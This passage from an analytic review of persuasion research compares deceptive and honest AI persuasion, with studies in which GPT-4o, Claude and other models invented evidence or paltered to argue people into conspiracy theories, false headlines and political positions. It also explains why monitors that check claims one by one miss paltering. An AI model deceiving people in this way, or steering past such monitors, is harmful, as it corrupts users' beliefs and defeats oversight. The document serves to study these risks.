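One participant in Study 2 thought the government might be spreading "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's rating of it rose from 49 to 99. By then the participant was writing about standing up to people in power. The second GPT-4o explained that the trails are contrails, and the rating fell to 10. This case is far more extreme than the average, but it shows that people may not hold a new belief firmly even when they rate it highly.

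In Study 4, people whom an AI had argued out of a theory still believed it less after a corrective conversation. The researchers had allowed the AIs to invent evidence on either side, so a person could learn that some of the arguments against a theory were false and still reject the theory. People misled into believing a theory usually kept much less of the change once the false claims were corrected.

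The design favours this result to some extent, since the correcting AI only had to argue against conspiracy theories. It had plenty of good evidence against most of them and could replace bad arguments with sound ones. It would have the same advantage outside the laboratory, but only where someone supplies the correction.

The laboratory correction was stronger than most people could expect in ordinary life because it came immediately, followed an explicit warning that the first AI had probably misled participants, and drew on a complete record of what that AI had said. Someone who has read false claims on a website or in a private chat would rarely get any of these advantages.

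The warning could also have produced a demand effect. A participant who has just confirmed that an AI probably lied to her may feel foolish rating the lie as likely to be true. This might help explain why belief ended below its starting point. The researchers did not test the warning and the conversation that followed separately, so either could have caused most of the drop in belief.

In Study 1, participants who heard the false case and then the correction also ended up believing the theory more than those who heard only the case against it. Their belief fell by a net 5.8 points, about half the 12.1-point fall in the other group. Perhaps the false arguments still had some effect after the correction. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because the correcting AI's task was to rebut particular claims, whereas the debunking AI tried to persuade people that the whole theory was false.

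Corrections may also be weaker against paltering, which is misleading someone with true claims, because an AI told to rebut false claims has less to rebut. In Study 3, the AI had to use only accurate claims, and the bunking group had the same corrective conversation, but the paper's main text gives no separate result for that correction.

### Deceptive persuasion over weeks

None of this shows how long a false belief would last if nobody corrected it. The paper's main text reports no ratings after the day of the conversation, either for people the AI misled or for those it argued out of a theory. No study seems to have followed uncorrected false beliefs created by an AI over several weeks, though one may exist. It is therefore unknown how long the effects of deceptive AI persuasion last, and there is no comparable result for deception to set against the two-month result for debunking.

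Ethical rules make such a study difficult. The participants in the 2026 experiments agreed to take part knowing the information might be inaccurate, and an MIT ethics committee classed the research as exempt. Even so, the researchers corrected everyone in the bunking groups before they left. Without the correction, a participant might spend the next two months believing the government was drugging the population, tell friends about it or refuse to trust a doctor.

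Promising to correct people at the end would not solve the problem. In the 2024 study, almost a third of participants did not come back after two months. If the same happened in a deceptive experiment, the researchers would never reach those participants, and the people misled most might be the least willing to hear a correction.

The political experiments come closest to the missing evidence. Researchers followed participants for a month, and some of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate, more so when the chatbots argued for right-leaning candidates. But the experiments measured support for a candidate or a position, which is neither true nor false. Rand's account does not cover whether views formed in less accurate conversations faded faster. The researchers could look for this pattern in their data, but accuracy was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the chatbots might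 explain it.

Safer designs could answer part of the question. Researchers could follow corrected participants for several weeks and compare them with people who never heard the false case. Psychologists have found that people often keep relying on a false claim after accepting that it was wrong (the continued influence effect), so belief might rise again as people forget the correction. Researchers could also persuade people of something false but harmless, such as a wrong account of how a minor invention came about, and wait a month before correcting it. That would reveal less about beliefs people care about.

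If the 2024 effect lasted because people had thought carefully about specific evidence, invented evidence might have an equally lasting effect, since people can rarely tell it from real evidence during the conversation. But someone who later looks up the strength of hot steel will find that engineers agree with the chatbot, but will find nothing about an invented document. This would give true beliefs an advantage that grows with time, though only among people who check. Those who look for more about a conspiracy theory may instead land on a site that promotes it and find plenty of support for the false belief.

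## What is the evidence that deceptive AI explanations persuade more than honest ones?

Researchers do not seem to have followed uncorrected false beliefs for weeks, so comparisons between honest and deceptive AI rely on what people believe immediately afterwards. On that measure, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab concluded in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024) that deception works better. In their experiment, 1,192 Americans rated statements with the help of an AI fact-checker. It gave a verdict on each statement, sometimes with a sentence or two of explanation, but did not hold a conversation.

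The experiment shows that a short false explanation can mislead people badly. It is weaker evidence that false explanations persuade more than honest ones, because participants already leaned towards the truth on average and so had more room to move away from it than towards it.

### An AI fact-checker that was often wrong

Each participant saw 20 statements, either all news headlines or all trivia, and rated each one from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The AI then gave its verdict, and the participant could revise the rating. One group saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the other also saw a reason for it. In both groups about half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, and the researchers revealed this only at the end.

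GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, wrote the explanations. For each statement, the researchers had it complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...". The explanation supporting the correct verdict counted as honest, and the one supporting the wrong verdict counted as deceptive. For a true headline saying that Joe Biden had visited US troops in Poland, the honest explanation was "Biden was in Poland in March." The deceptive one was "Biden has never visited troops in Poland," followed by a claim that he had visited troops in Germany.

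Honest explanations changed people's ratings of true headlines by 0.54 points on average, and deceptive ones by 0.94, a difference of 0.40. For false headlines, the changes were 0.39 and 0.68, a difference of 0.29. These differences would be about 10 and 7 points on a belief scale from 0 to 100. Both were statistically significant, although the type of explanation accounted for only 4% of the variation in how much ratings changed for true headlines and 2% for false ones. The paper's table labels the two results "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", but the number of ratings in it matches the 6,000 that 300 people gave to headlines, so both results are for headlines, as the paper's text says.

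### What the label did and what the explanation added

People who see a wrong label with an explanation might be following only the label, so Danry and colleagues compared feedback with and without explanations. Adding up the coefficients in their statistical model gives the average rating after each kind of feedback. The first row shows starting ratings, estimated from the size of the changes. For example, honest explanations lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.39 points to 1.61, so the average rating must have started at about 2.0.

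| Feedback from the AI | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| None yet (estimate) | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

After deceptive explanations, people rated the false headlines as more likely to be true than the true ones.

Compared with a correct label, a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01. The paper gives −1.72 for true headlines, but this is the difference between the label's effects on true and false headlines, so the effect on true headlines alone is 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01. Explanations widened the difference between wrong and correct feedback by 0.32 on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. The paper's figure of −0.72 for true headlines needs the same adjustment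 (0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40).

Part of that widening comes from honest explanations, which pushed ratings in the right direction. The deceptive text alone added about 0.25 points to the effect of a wrong label on both true and false headlines. Honest text added less, 0.07 points on false headlines and 0.15 on true ones. The label had a larger effect than either kind of text.

Explanations made no significant difference to belief in trivia. A wrong label raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points compared with a correct label, and a deceptive explanation added 0.01. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing about trivia because little is at stake. Or the labels may have already moved people so far that an explanation could add little. The evidence that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones comes only from headlines.

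### Who was easier to mislead

The researchers classified an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is correct, and as invalid otherwise. The deceptive explanation is valid because if Biden had never visited troops in Poland, the headline about his visit would have to be false. The honest one is invalid because he could have been in Poland without seeing any troops.

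Invalid reasoning weakened the effect of deceptive explanations on false headlines by 0.35 points (p = 0.02), but it made no significant difference on true headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could protect them. However, the experiment used only 11 false headlines, four with valid deceptive explanations and seven with invalid ones. Some of the invalid explanations were plainly irrelevant. For example, the explanation for a headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce was a quotation about Hillary Clinton's candidacy, which people could find unconvincing without any training in logic.

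Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In earlier research, people who did well on such tests were better at spotting false news. In this study, participants' scores made no significant difference to how much wrong labels or deceptive explanations swayed them.

A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by about 0.35 points more for each extra standard deviation of trust in the AI. The additional effect of a deceptive explanation was about the same whether or not people trusted the AI. Participants answered the trust questions at the end, so some may have reported more trust because the AI had already persuaded them.

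The paper reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false news, by 0.18 points per standard deviation. This mostly erased an advantage they had with honest explanations, when they believed false headlines about 0.18 points less than others did. Adding up all the relevant coefficients, they still believed false headlines about 0.05 points less than others after deceptive explanations. Participants also rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, and a detailed explanation may itself make someone feel well informed.

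### Room to move

Suppose someone rates a true headline 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. An honest AI can raise that rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive AI can lower it by up to 3. If each AI moves the rating 30% of the way to its end of the scale, the honest one will change it by 0.3 points and the deceptive one by 0.9. A researcher who compares these changes will conclude that deception is three times as persuasive, even though both AIs closed the same share of the distance available to them.

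The same problem affects the actual results. People initially rated true headlines at about 3.3, so an honest explanation could raise the rating by at most 1.7 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by up to 2.3. The imbalance was much greater for false headlines, which started at about 2.0. An honest explanation could lower that rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one could raise it by up to 3.

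Deception's advantage holds only for true headlines when each change in belief is divided by the room available for it. On true headlines, honest explanations closed about 31% of the distance and deceptive ones about 41%. On false headlines, honest explanations closed about 40% and deceptive ones about 23%. Explanations arguing that a headline was false therefore closed about 40% of the distance whether or not they were right, while those arguing that it was true closed less. The AI was better at creating doubt than belief, and this difference mattered more than its honesty. This is a rough calculation from published averages, and a percentage of the available room is only one way to adjust for starting points, but the advantage of deception clearly depends on the choice of adjustment.

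Labels shown without explanations provide a second check, because they contain no argument that could be more or less persuasive. Because participants were randomly assigned, those who saw only labels should have started from roughly the same ratings as everyone else. If so, a wrong label moved ratings of true headlines about 0.3 points more than a correct one did, compared with a difference of 0.40 for explanations. For false headlines, the difference was about 0.1 for labels and 0.29 for explanations. The label estimates could easily be off by 0.1, but they suggest that much of the difference between deceptive and honest explanations would have appeared without the explanations.

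Danry and colleagues offer a different reason for their result. False news spreads further than true news partly because it is more novel and provokes more fear, disgust and surprise, and they suspect that deceptive explanations benefit in the same way. This could explain some of the explanations' added effect, but it explains the labels' effect less well, since "This is false" is no more emotional when the label is wrong.

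The researchers also measured the absolute size of each change, so they would have counted someone who moved away from the AI's verdict as persuaded. This hardly exaggerated the effect of deception, however. If everyone had moved towards the AI's verdict, the average ratings of true headlines after honest and deceptive explanations should have been 1.48 points apart (0.54 plus 0.94). They were 1.41 points apart, so few people can have moved the other way.

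### The other limits of the experiment

Danry and colleagues preregistered an analysis plan that covered labels with and without explanations. They state in the paper that the plan did not include the comparison between honest and deceptive explanations, so the result that gave the paper its title is exploratory. The researchers could have chosen how to measure it after seeing the data, and another team would need to repeat it with the measure fixed beforehand.

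Another concern is that the study used only 28 headlines, 17 of them true, and each headline had just one honest and one deceptive explanation. An unusually strong or weak explanation could therefore shift the results noticeably, even though almost 600 people rated the headlines.

The honest explanations were also weaker than they might have been. GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. The researchers ranked them by how closely they matched the headline, checked them, and then discarded some at random until valid and invalid explanations were roughly balanced. As a result, 14 of the 28 honest explanations did not logically support their verdict. One of them, meant to show that a headline was false, begins "This is a matter of some dispute." Another makes a factual error, calling Jens Stoltenberg NATO's deputy secretary-general when he was the secretary-general.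 An AI arguing for the truth could normally make a stronger case, because the evidence supports its claims.

Newer models would write better deceptive and honest explanations. Danry and colleagues expect these models to be more dangerous as deceivers, which is plausible, but the GPT-3 results don't indicate which kind of explanation would improve more. The researchers did not contact participants again, so the experiment cannot show whether the belief changes from either kind of explanation lasted.

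The peer-reviewed version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), appeared at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference. It concentrates on the 589 people who rated headlines and drops the trivia results from its main findings. The key figures match the preprint's, and the comparison between honest and deceptive explanations is still marked as not preregistered. Danry and colleagues corrected a sentence in the preprint which said that invalid deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, when the figures showed a decrease. They also acknowledge that they mainly studied short-term effects. The full new title describes deceptive explanations as changing beliefs "more often", but the analysis still measures how far ratings moved, not how often they changed.

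The same group earlier described deceptive AI systems as "just as convincing as honest AI systems" in the title of a manuscript listed on the project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*. The change to "more convincing" may reflect new data or a new analysis. One might also expect such a change if the true difference is small and depends on the statements and the measure.

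### Arguments with permission to invent facts

In April 2024, a few months before the preprint, Anthropic published a study of how persuasive its Claude models were. It covered 28 policy topics on which few people have firm views, such as rules for space exploration. Each topic had one claim in favour and one against. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated their support again.

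Anthropic's researchers prompted the models to write in four styles. One asked for a case that would win over a sceptic, one for an expert persuader's rhetorical techniques, and one for logical reasoning. The fourth, called "Deceptive", let the model make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. The researchers report that the deceptive style was the most persuasive overall. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, even when the evidence was inaccurate. The researchers suggest that readers may not check what they are told.

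This supports the idea that invented evidence persuades, but Anthropic does not give figures in its text for the gap between styles or report a statistical test of it. The study mainly aimed to compare models with one another and with human writers, so the headline results average the four styles together. It had 3,832 participants, but only three people rated each argument. If each model wrote one argument per claim in each style, the score for a single model in a single style would be based on 168 ratings. Most people did not change their rating or raised it by one point, so small differences between styles would be hard to detect.

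Unlike the MIT experiment, the study tested opinions, such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated", which are not true or false in the way that a headline is. The deceptive style could include false statements, but it was not arguing for a false conclusion. Differences in how far beliefs had room to move are less of a problem here, because every style argued for the same claims. The result suggests that freedom to invent evidence gives an AI some advantage when the truth doesn't favour either side.

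As a control, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and people's ratings hardly changed. So invented evidence probably works best when people do not already know the answer.

### Later experiments with right and wrong answers

No later study seems to have repeated the MIT experiment exactly, but researchers have since compared correct and incorrect AI advice in other ways. Most of their results suggest that correct advice is as persuasive as incorrect advice, or slightly more so.

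*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence, from four preregistered experiments. The researchers wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, so about as many people started from the wrong answer as from the right one. This largely removes the imbalance in the headline experiment, because there was about as much room to move people toward the right answer as toward the wrong one.

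Participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The AI argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Jones and colleagues had predicted that it would be more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but they found only limited support for this. The truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their answer. It had no advantage when the AI stated an answer without discussing it.

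In the first experiment, some participants talked with an AI that argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations. When it argued for a wrong answer in the fifth, it shifted their confidence by 46 points, close to its average of 45 across all fifth conversations. This is no evidence that wrong answers were more persuasive, but only 24 people heard one, so the experiment could not have detected a modest difference.

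More worryingly, people could not tell from the conversations alone which AI was reliable. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the advice of a consistently right AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

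Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, reached a similar result for short explanations. They showed more than 200 people correct AI answers with ordinary explanations, and wrong answers with explanations designed to sound convincing. People reported nearly identical trust in both. Wrong answers were most likely to keep people's trust when the question was hard and the explanation sounded like an expert's, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. People were less vulnerable on questions about mathematics and law, perhaps because they could follow the reasoning. The study measured trust rather than change of belief, so it is only indirect evidence about persuasion, but it suggests that misleading explanations can match honest ones without surpassing them.

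Explanations can also make people more likely to accept AI answers in general. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an AI's answer was right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning, or an explanation it wrote afterwards, judged more of its answers to be correct. The size of this effect is uncertain because each group had only 25 people. The result fits the MIT finding that explanations added to the effect of a label. That finding was part of the registered plan and is better supported than the claim that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones.

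A fairer comparison would start with people who are unsure and have the same AI argue each side of the same kind of claim in a full conversation. Costello and colleagues did this in the first two experiments of their 2026 paper. GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 and 11.9 points when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 and 12.9 points when it argued against it, so deception had no clear advantage.

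## Does an AI persuade better when it may say false things?

In their first two experiments of 2026, Costello and colleagues let the AI invent evidence whichever side it argued, and it moved people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. That result does not show how much the invented evidence helped. Two large studies of political persuasion, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, provide a partial answer. The researchers fact-checked their chatbots' claims, so they could see how accuracy changed as persuasion rose.

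### What made political chatbots persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that position, and rated it again. The 707 positions covered subjects such as immigration, housing and taxation. The average chatbot condition moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

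These experiments can show whether an AI persuades better when it makes false claims in its arguments. They cannot compare arguments for true and false conclusions, because an opinion about taxation is neither true nor false.

The researchers varied the models' size, instructions and post-training, the further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. The table shows each change in persuasion alongside the change in the share of claims that a fact-checking AI rated accurate.

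| What changed | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 | Higher in larger models with identical post-training, erratic among commercial models |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A reward model choosing each reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
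| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |

The two versions of GPT-4o seem to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second AI, the reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This lifted a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, on top of an estimated baseline of 9.8.

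Personalisation added only 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5. In one version, the researchers gave the model each participant's starting attitude and written reasons for it, much as the conspiracy dialogues do. The comparison chatbots could also respond to what people told them during the conversation, so the small gain doesn't rule out a larger effect from tailoring. A 200-word message that allowed no reply had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

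The most effective of eight instructions given to the model was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, recasting an argument in the listener's moral terms and drawing out a voter's own experiences, were less effective than that simple instruction.

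The facts instruction seems to have worked by getting the model to make more claims. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion averaged 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the link could be much weaker.

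Many of the extra claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 81% of all 466,769 claims did. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were under the facts instruction. Newer models were not reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of the claims by GPT-4.5, one of the largest models tested, were inaccurate. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which is over two years older. An AI also graded these claims, though its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers in a validation sample.

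Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every choice made to maximize persuasion would move people by 15.9 points. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average condition produced 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about one to between six and seven, but accurate claims would also more than triple.

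### Did the false claims cause the persuasion?

These figures have two possible explanations. False claims may persuade better than true ones, since an AI that invents a statistic can make it fit the argument. Alternatively, the errors may be a side effect of making many claims, since an AI that has to produce 25 in nine minutes can run short of solid facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for errors as a by-product. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. Fine-tuning also made models nearly 5 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive, which would be surprising if errors had caused much of the persuasion.

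They also tested the question directly by telling Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts (p = .157). The p-value implies a 95% interval from about 1.7 points worse to 0.3 points better, so the instruction to fabricate is unlikely to have helped much. However, it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that telling this model to lie didn't make it more persuasive, but weak evidence about how persuasive a conversation full of lies would be.

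In the British data, false claims accompanied persuasion but probably did not cause it, on questions where an honest arguer already had plenty of true points to make. The subheading of Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* goes further than these data support when it calls AIs "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying."

In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues told chatbots to be truthful while arguing for a leading candidate before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The US experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and the shift of almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris mentioned earlier took about six minutes of conversation, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The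 effects in Canada and Poland were larger. The Star's *Studies* (2025), an AFP report, gives shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters, while Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports 10 points or more in many cases.

Chatbots were more persuasive when they used fact-based arguments than when they discussed a candidate's personality, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* AFP reported that chatbots that had to avoid facts were far less persuasive. A similar drop occurred in the No Facts version of the conspiracy dialogues, although politics and conspiracy theories differ in most other ways.

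The chatbots made inaccurate claims despite being told to be truthful, and in all three countries they made more of them when supporting the right-leaning candidate, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that the cause is an imbalance in what the models know. If the text a model learned from contains fewer accurate arguments for one side, the model may fill the gap with errors even when nobody wants it to lie. The automated fact-checking could also have been stricter with one side, although it agreed closely with human fact-checkers.

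The experiment shows that a chatbot instructed to be honest can shift voters by several points, and that the instruction does not guarantee accuracy. The difference between left and right does not show whether the errors helped, because the candidates also differ in the arguments available for them and the voters who need persuading.

### AI against expert human persuaders

Newer models can persuade people better than human experts can, and again the reason seems to be the amount of information they provide. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to human persuaders in typed conversations with 6,923 people. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

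On British policy questions, AI shifted opinion by about 14 points compared with an unrelated chat. Members of the public shifted it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, reached 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They reached 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement.

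An AI reply averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the number of claims explains much of the advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, that number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But their figures also suggest that a debater's claim was more persuasive than an AI's. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were.

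The same data give the best evidence so far on whether people discount falsehoods during a conversation. If they did, the number of accurate claims should predict persuasion better than the total number of claims, but it did not, accounting for only 75% of the variation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up." Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

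These are associations, since nobody randomly assigned the false claims. They suggest that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. If so, lying helps an AI persuade only when it would otherwise run out of useful things to say, which rarely happens on policy questions, where both sides have real facts to cite.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. So the AI's advantage also held when people gave real money, although the amounts were small.

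The advantage shrank greatly with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, somewhat less than the half that Rand mentioned to AFP.

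### An AI restricted to accurate claims

Conspiracy theories are harder to argue for honestly than policies, because far less accurate evidence supports them. In Study 3 of their 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues tested what happens when the AI is not allowed to invent evidence, as it was in Study 2. They repeated Study 2 with ordinary GPT-4o and 818 new participants, but added a truth constraint, which told the AI that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

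Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points (8.7 to 13.3), about as much as before. Bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points (2.5 to 6.6), compared with 11.9 in Study 2. The accuracy scores show how much the instruction changed what the AI said. Claims scoring under 40 out of 100 again count as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Direction | Average accuracy score | False claims | Change in belief, in points |
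|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | Bunking | 65.0 | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | Debunking | 77.2 | 11.8% | −12.1 |
| Standard, free to invent | Bunking | 67.5 | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard, free to invent | Debunking | 87.0 | 4.5% | −12.9 |
| Standard, truth constraint | Bunking | 85.6 | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Standard, truth constraint | Debunking | 89.9 | 4.0% | −11.0 |

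The constraint cut false claims in bunking by about three-quarters. It changed the debunking AI much less, because standard GPT-4o already made few false claims when the evidence supported its argument. The version without safeguards made more false claims while debunking but was no more persuasive.

Part of the loss in bunking came from the 60 conversations (14.8%) in which GPT-4o did not try to promote the theory. Costello and colleagues read these conversations and found that the AI had often begun to present accurate information and then argued against the theory it was supposed to support. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations (7.9 to 21.0), at least as much as in deliberate debunking.

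The rest of the reduction came from weaker arguments. When the constrained AI did promote the theory, it kept only 64% of the standard model's effect and 57% of the effect of the model without safeguards. It made about as many checkable claims, with an average of 12.0 per conversation in Study 3 and 12.6 in Study 2 across bunking and debunking combined, but it could no longer invent decisive evidence. This goes beyond the political findings, in which the number of claims seemed to matter much more than whether they were true.

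Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker bunking "largely" to the conversations in which the AI debunked instead, but the split appears more even in their published figures. If 14.8% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average and the overall average was a rise of 4.6, the other conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8 points. Of the 7.3 points lost since Study 2, about 4 therefore came from weaker arguments and about 3 from the AI arguing the other way. These estimates are approximate because the published averages are adjusted for starting belief.

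The 64% may make honest bunking look stronger than it is. GPT-4o probably abandoned the theories with the least evidence behind them, which left the more defensible ones in the comparison. To allow for this, Costello and colleagues compared the conversations in which the AI had agreed to bunk with debunking conversations in which it would have agreed to bunk if asked. Bunking was still 3.1 points less effective, but the interval ran from 0.06 to 6.12, so the difference could be negligible.

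In Study 3, the researchers randomly assigned participants to bunking or debunking, so the advantage of debunking under the constraint is an experimental result. It is less certain that the constraint made bunking less effective, because that claim depends on comparing two separately recruited groups. The average participant was 48 years old in Study 3 and 59 in Study 2, but debunking worked about equally well in both, which suggests that the groups were similarly persuadable. Costello and colleagues did not separately preregister Study 3 and describe all its results as exploratory. Nobody seems to have repeated Study 3 with another model, and GPT-4o was already old when the paper came out.

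The accuracy scores also have limits, since AI systems did all the checking. One model extracted the claims and selected those specific enough to check, and another, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, searched the web and scored them. If Sonar Pro lowers a claim's score because the claim often appears alongside a conspiracy theory, the scores exaggerate how inaccurate the bunking AI's claims were. But this bias would not easily explain the large change in scores after a single instruction, because the theories were of the same kind in each experiment.

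### Misleading people with true claims

Bunking raised belief even under the truth constraint. Some of this effect may come from the 5.9% of claims that were false. But Costello and colleagues found that belief also rose in the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations in each experiment, by 10.7 points with the version without safeguards, 11.5 with the standard version and 5.1 under the truth constraint. These increases are close to the averages for all bunking conversations, especially the last two.

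Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It could choose suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true statements to imply something false. For example, an AI arguing that aircraft spread mind-control chemicals could point out that the CIA secretly experimented on people under MK Ultra and that some aircraft release chemicals to produce rain. Both statements are true, but together they give no reason to think that airliner trails control anyone.

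The evidence for paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is indirect. The researchers did not randomly assign accuracy, and an AI probably makes more accurate claims about theories that have some truth in them, which may also be easier to promote. A conversation with a high average accuracy score could still contain one invented document that accounted for most of the persuasion. A proper test would have an AI argue for the same theory twice, once using only statements that human fact-checkers had confirmed and once using invented facts.

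If paltering does explain the remaining effect, checking claims one by one will miss much of the deception. Under the truth constraint, 5.9% of the bunking AI's claims and 4.0% of the debunking AI's claims were false. With about 12 checkable claims per conversation, that is roughly 0.7 and 0.5 false claims per conversation. A moderator who checked every claim in a single conversation could hardly tell from the result which AI was misleading people. Costello and colleagues expect automated systems that monitor AI for deception to have the same difficulty.

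Checking the conclusion works better, at least for conspiracy theories, because the same fact-checker rated nearly all the theories false. But the monitor first has to identify the conclusion the AI is steering people toward, and a paltering AI can leave it unstated for listeners to draw themselves. With a policy or a candidate, there is usually no true or false conclusion to check, so a monitor would have to judge which facts the AI had left out.

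## Why do some studies favour deception and others find truth as strong?

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it argued people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them. When it had to be accurate, it was better at debunking the theories than promoting them. Danry and colleagues reported an advantage for deceptive explanations, while Jones and colleagues mostly found no difference between arguing for right and wrong answers. The studies disagree partly because the reasons to expect truth to win hold only under certain conditions, and the studies created different ones.

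### The argument for a truth advantage

A truth advantage is the tendency, if there is one, for true conclusions to be easier to argue people into than false ones. The argument that it exists goes like this:

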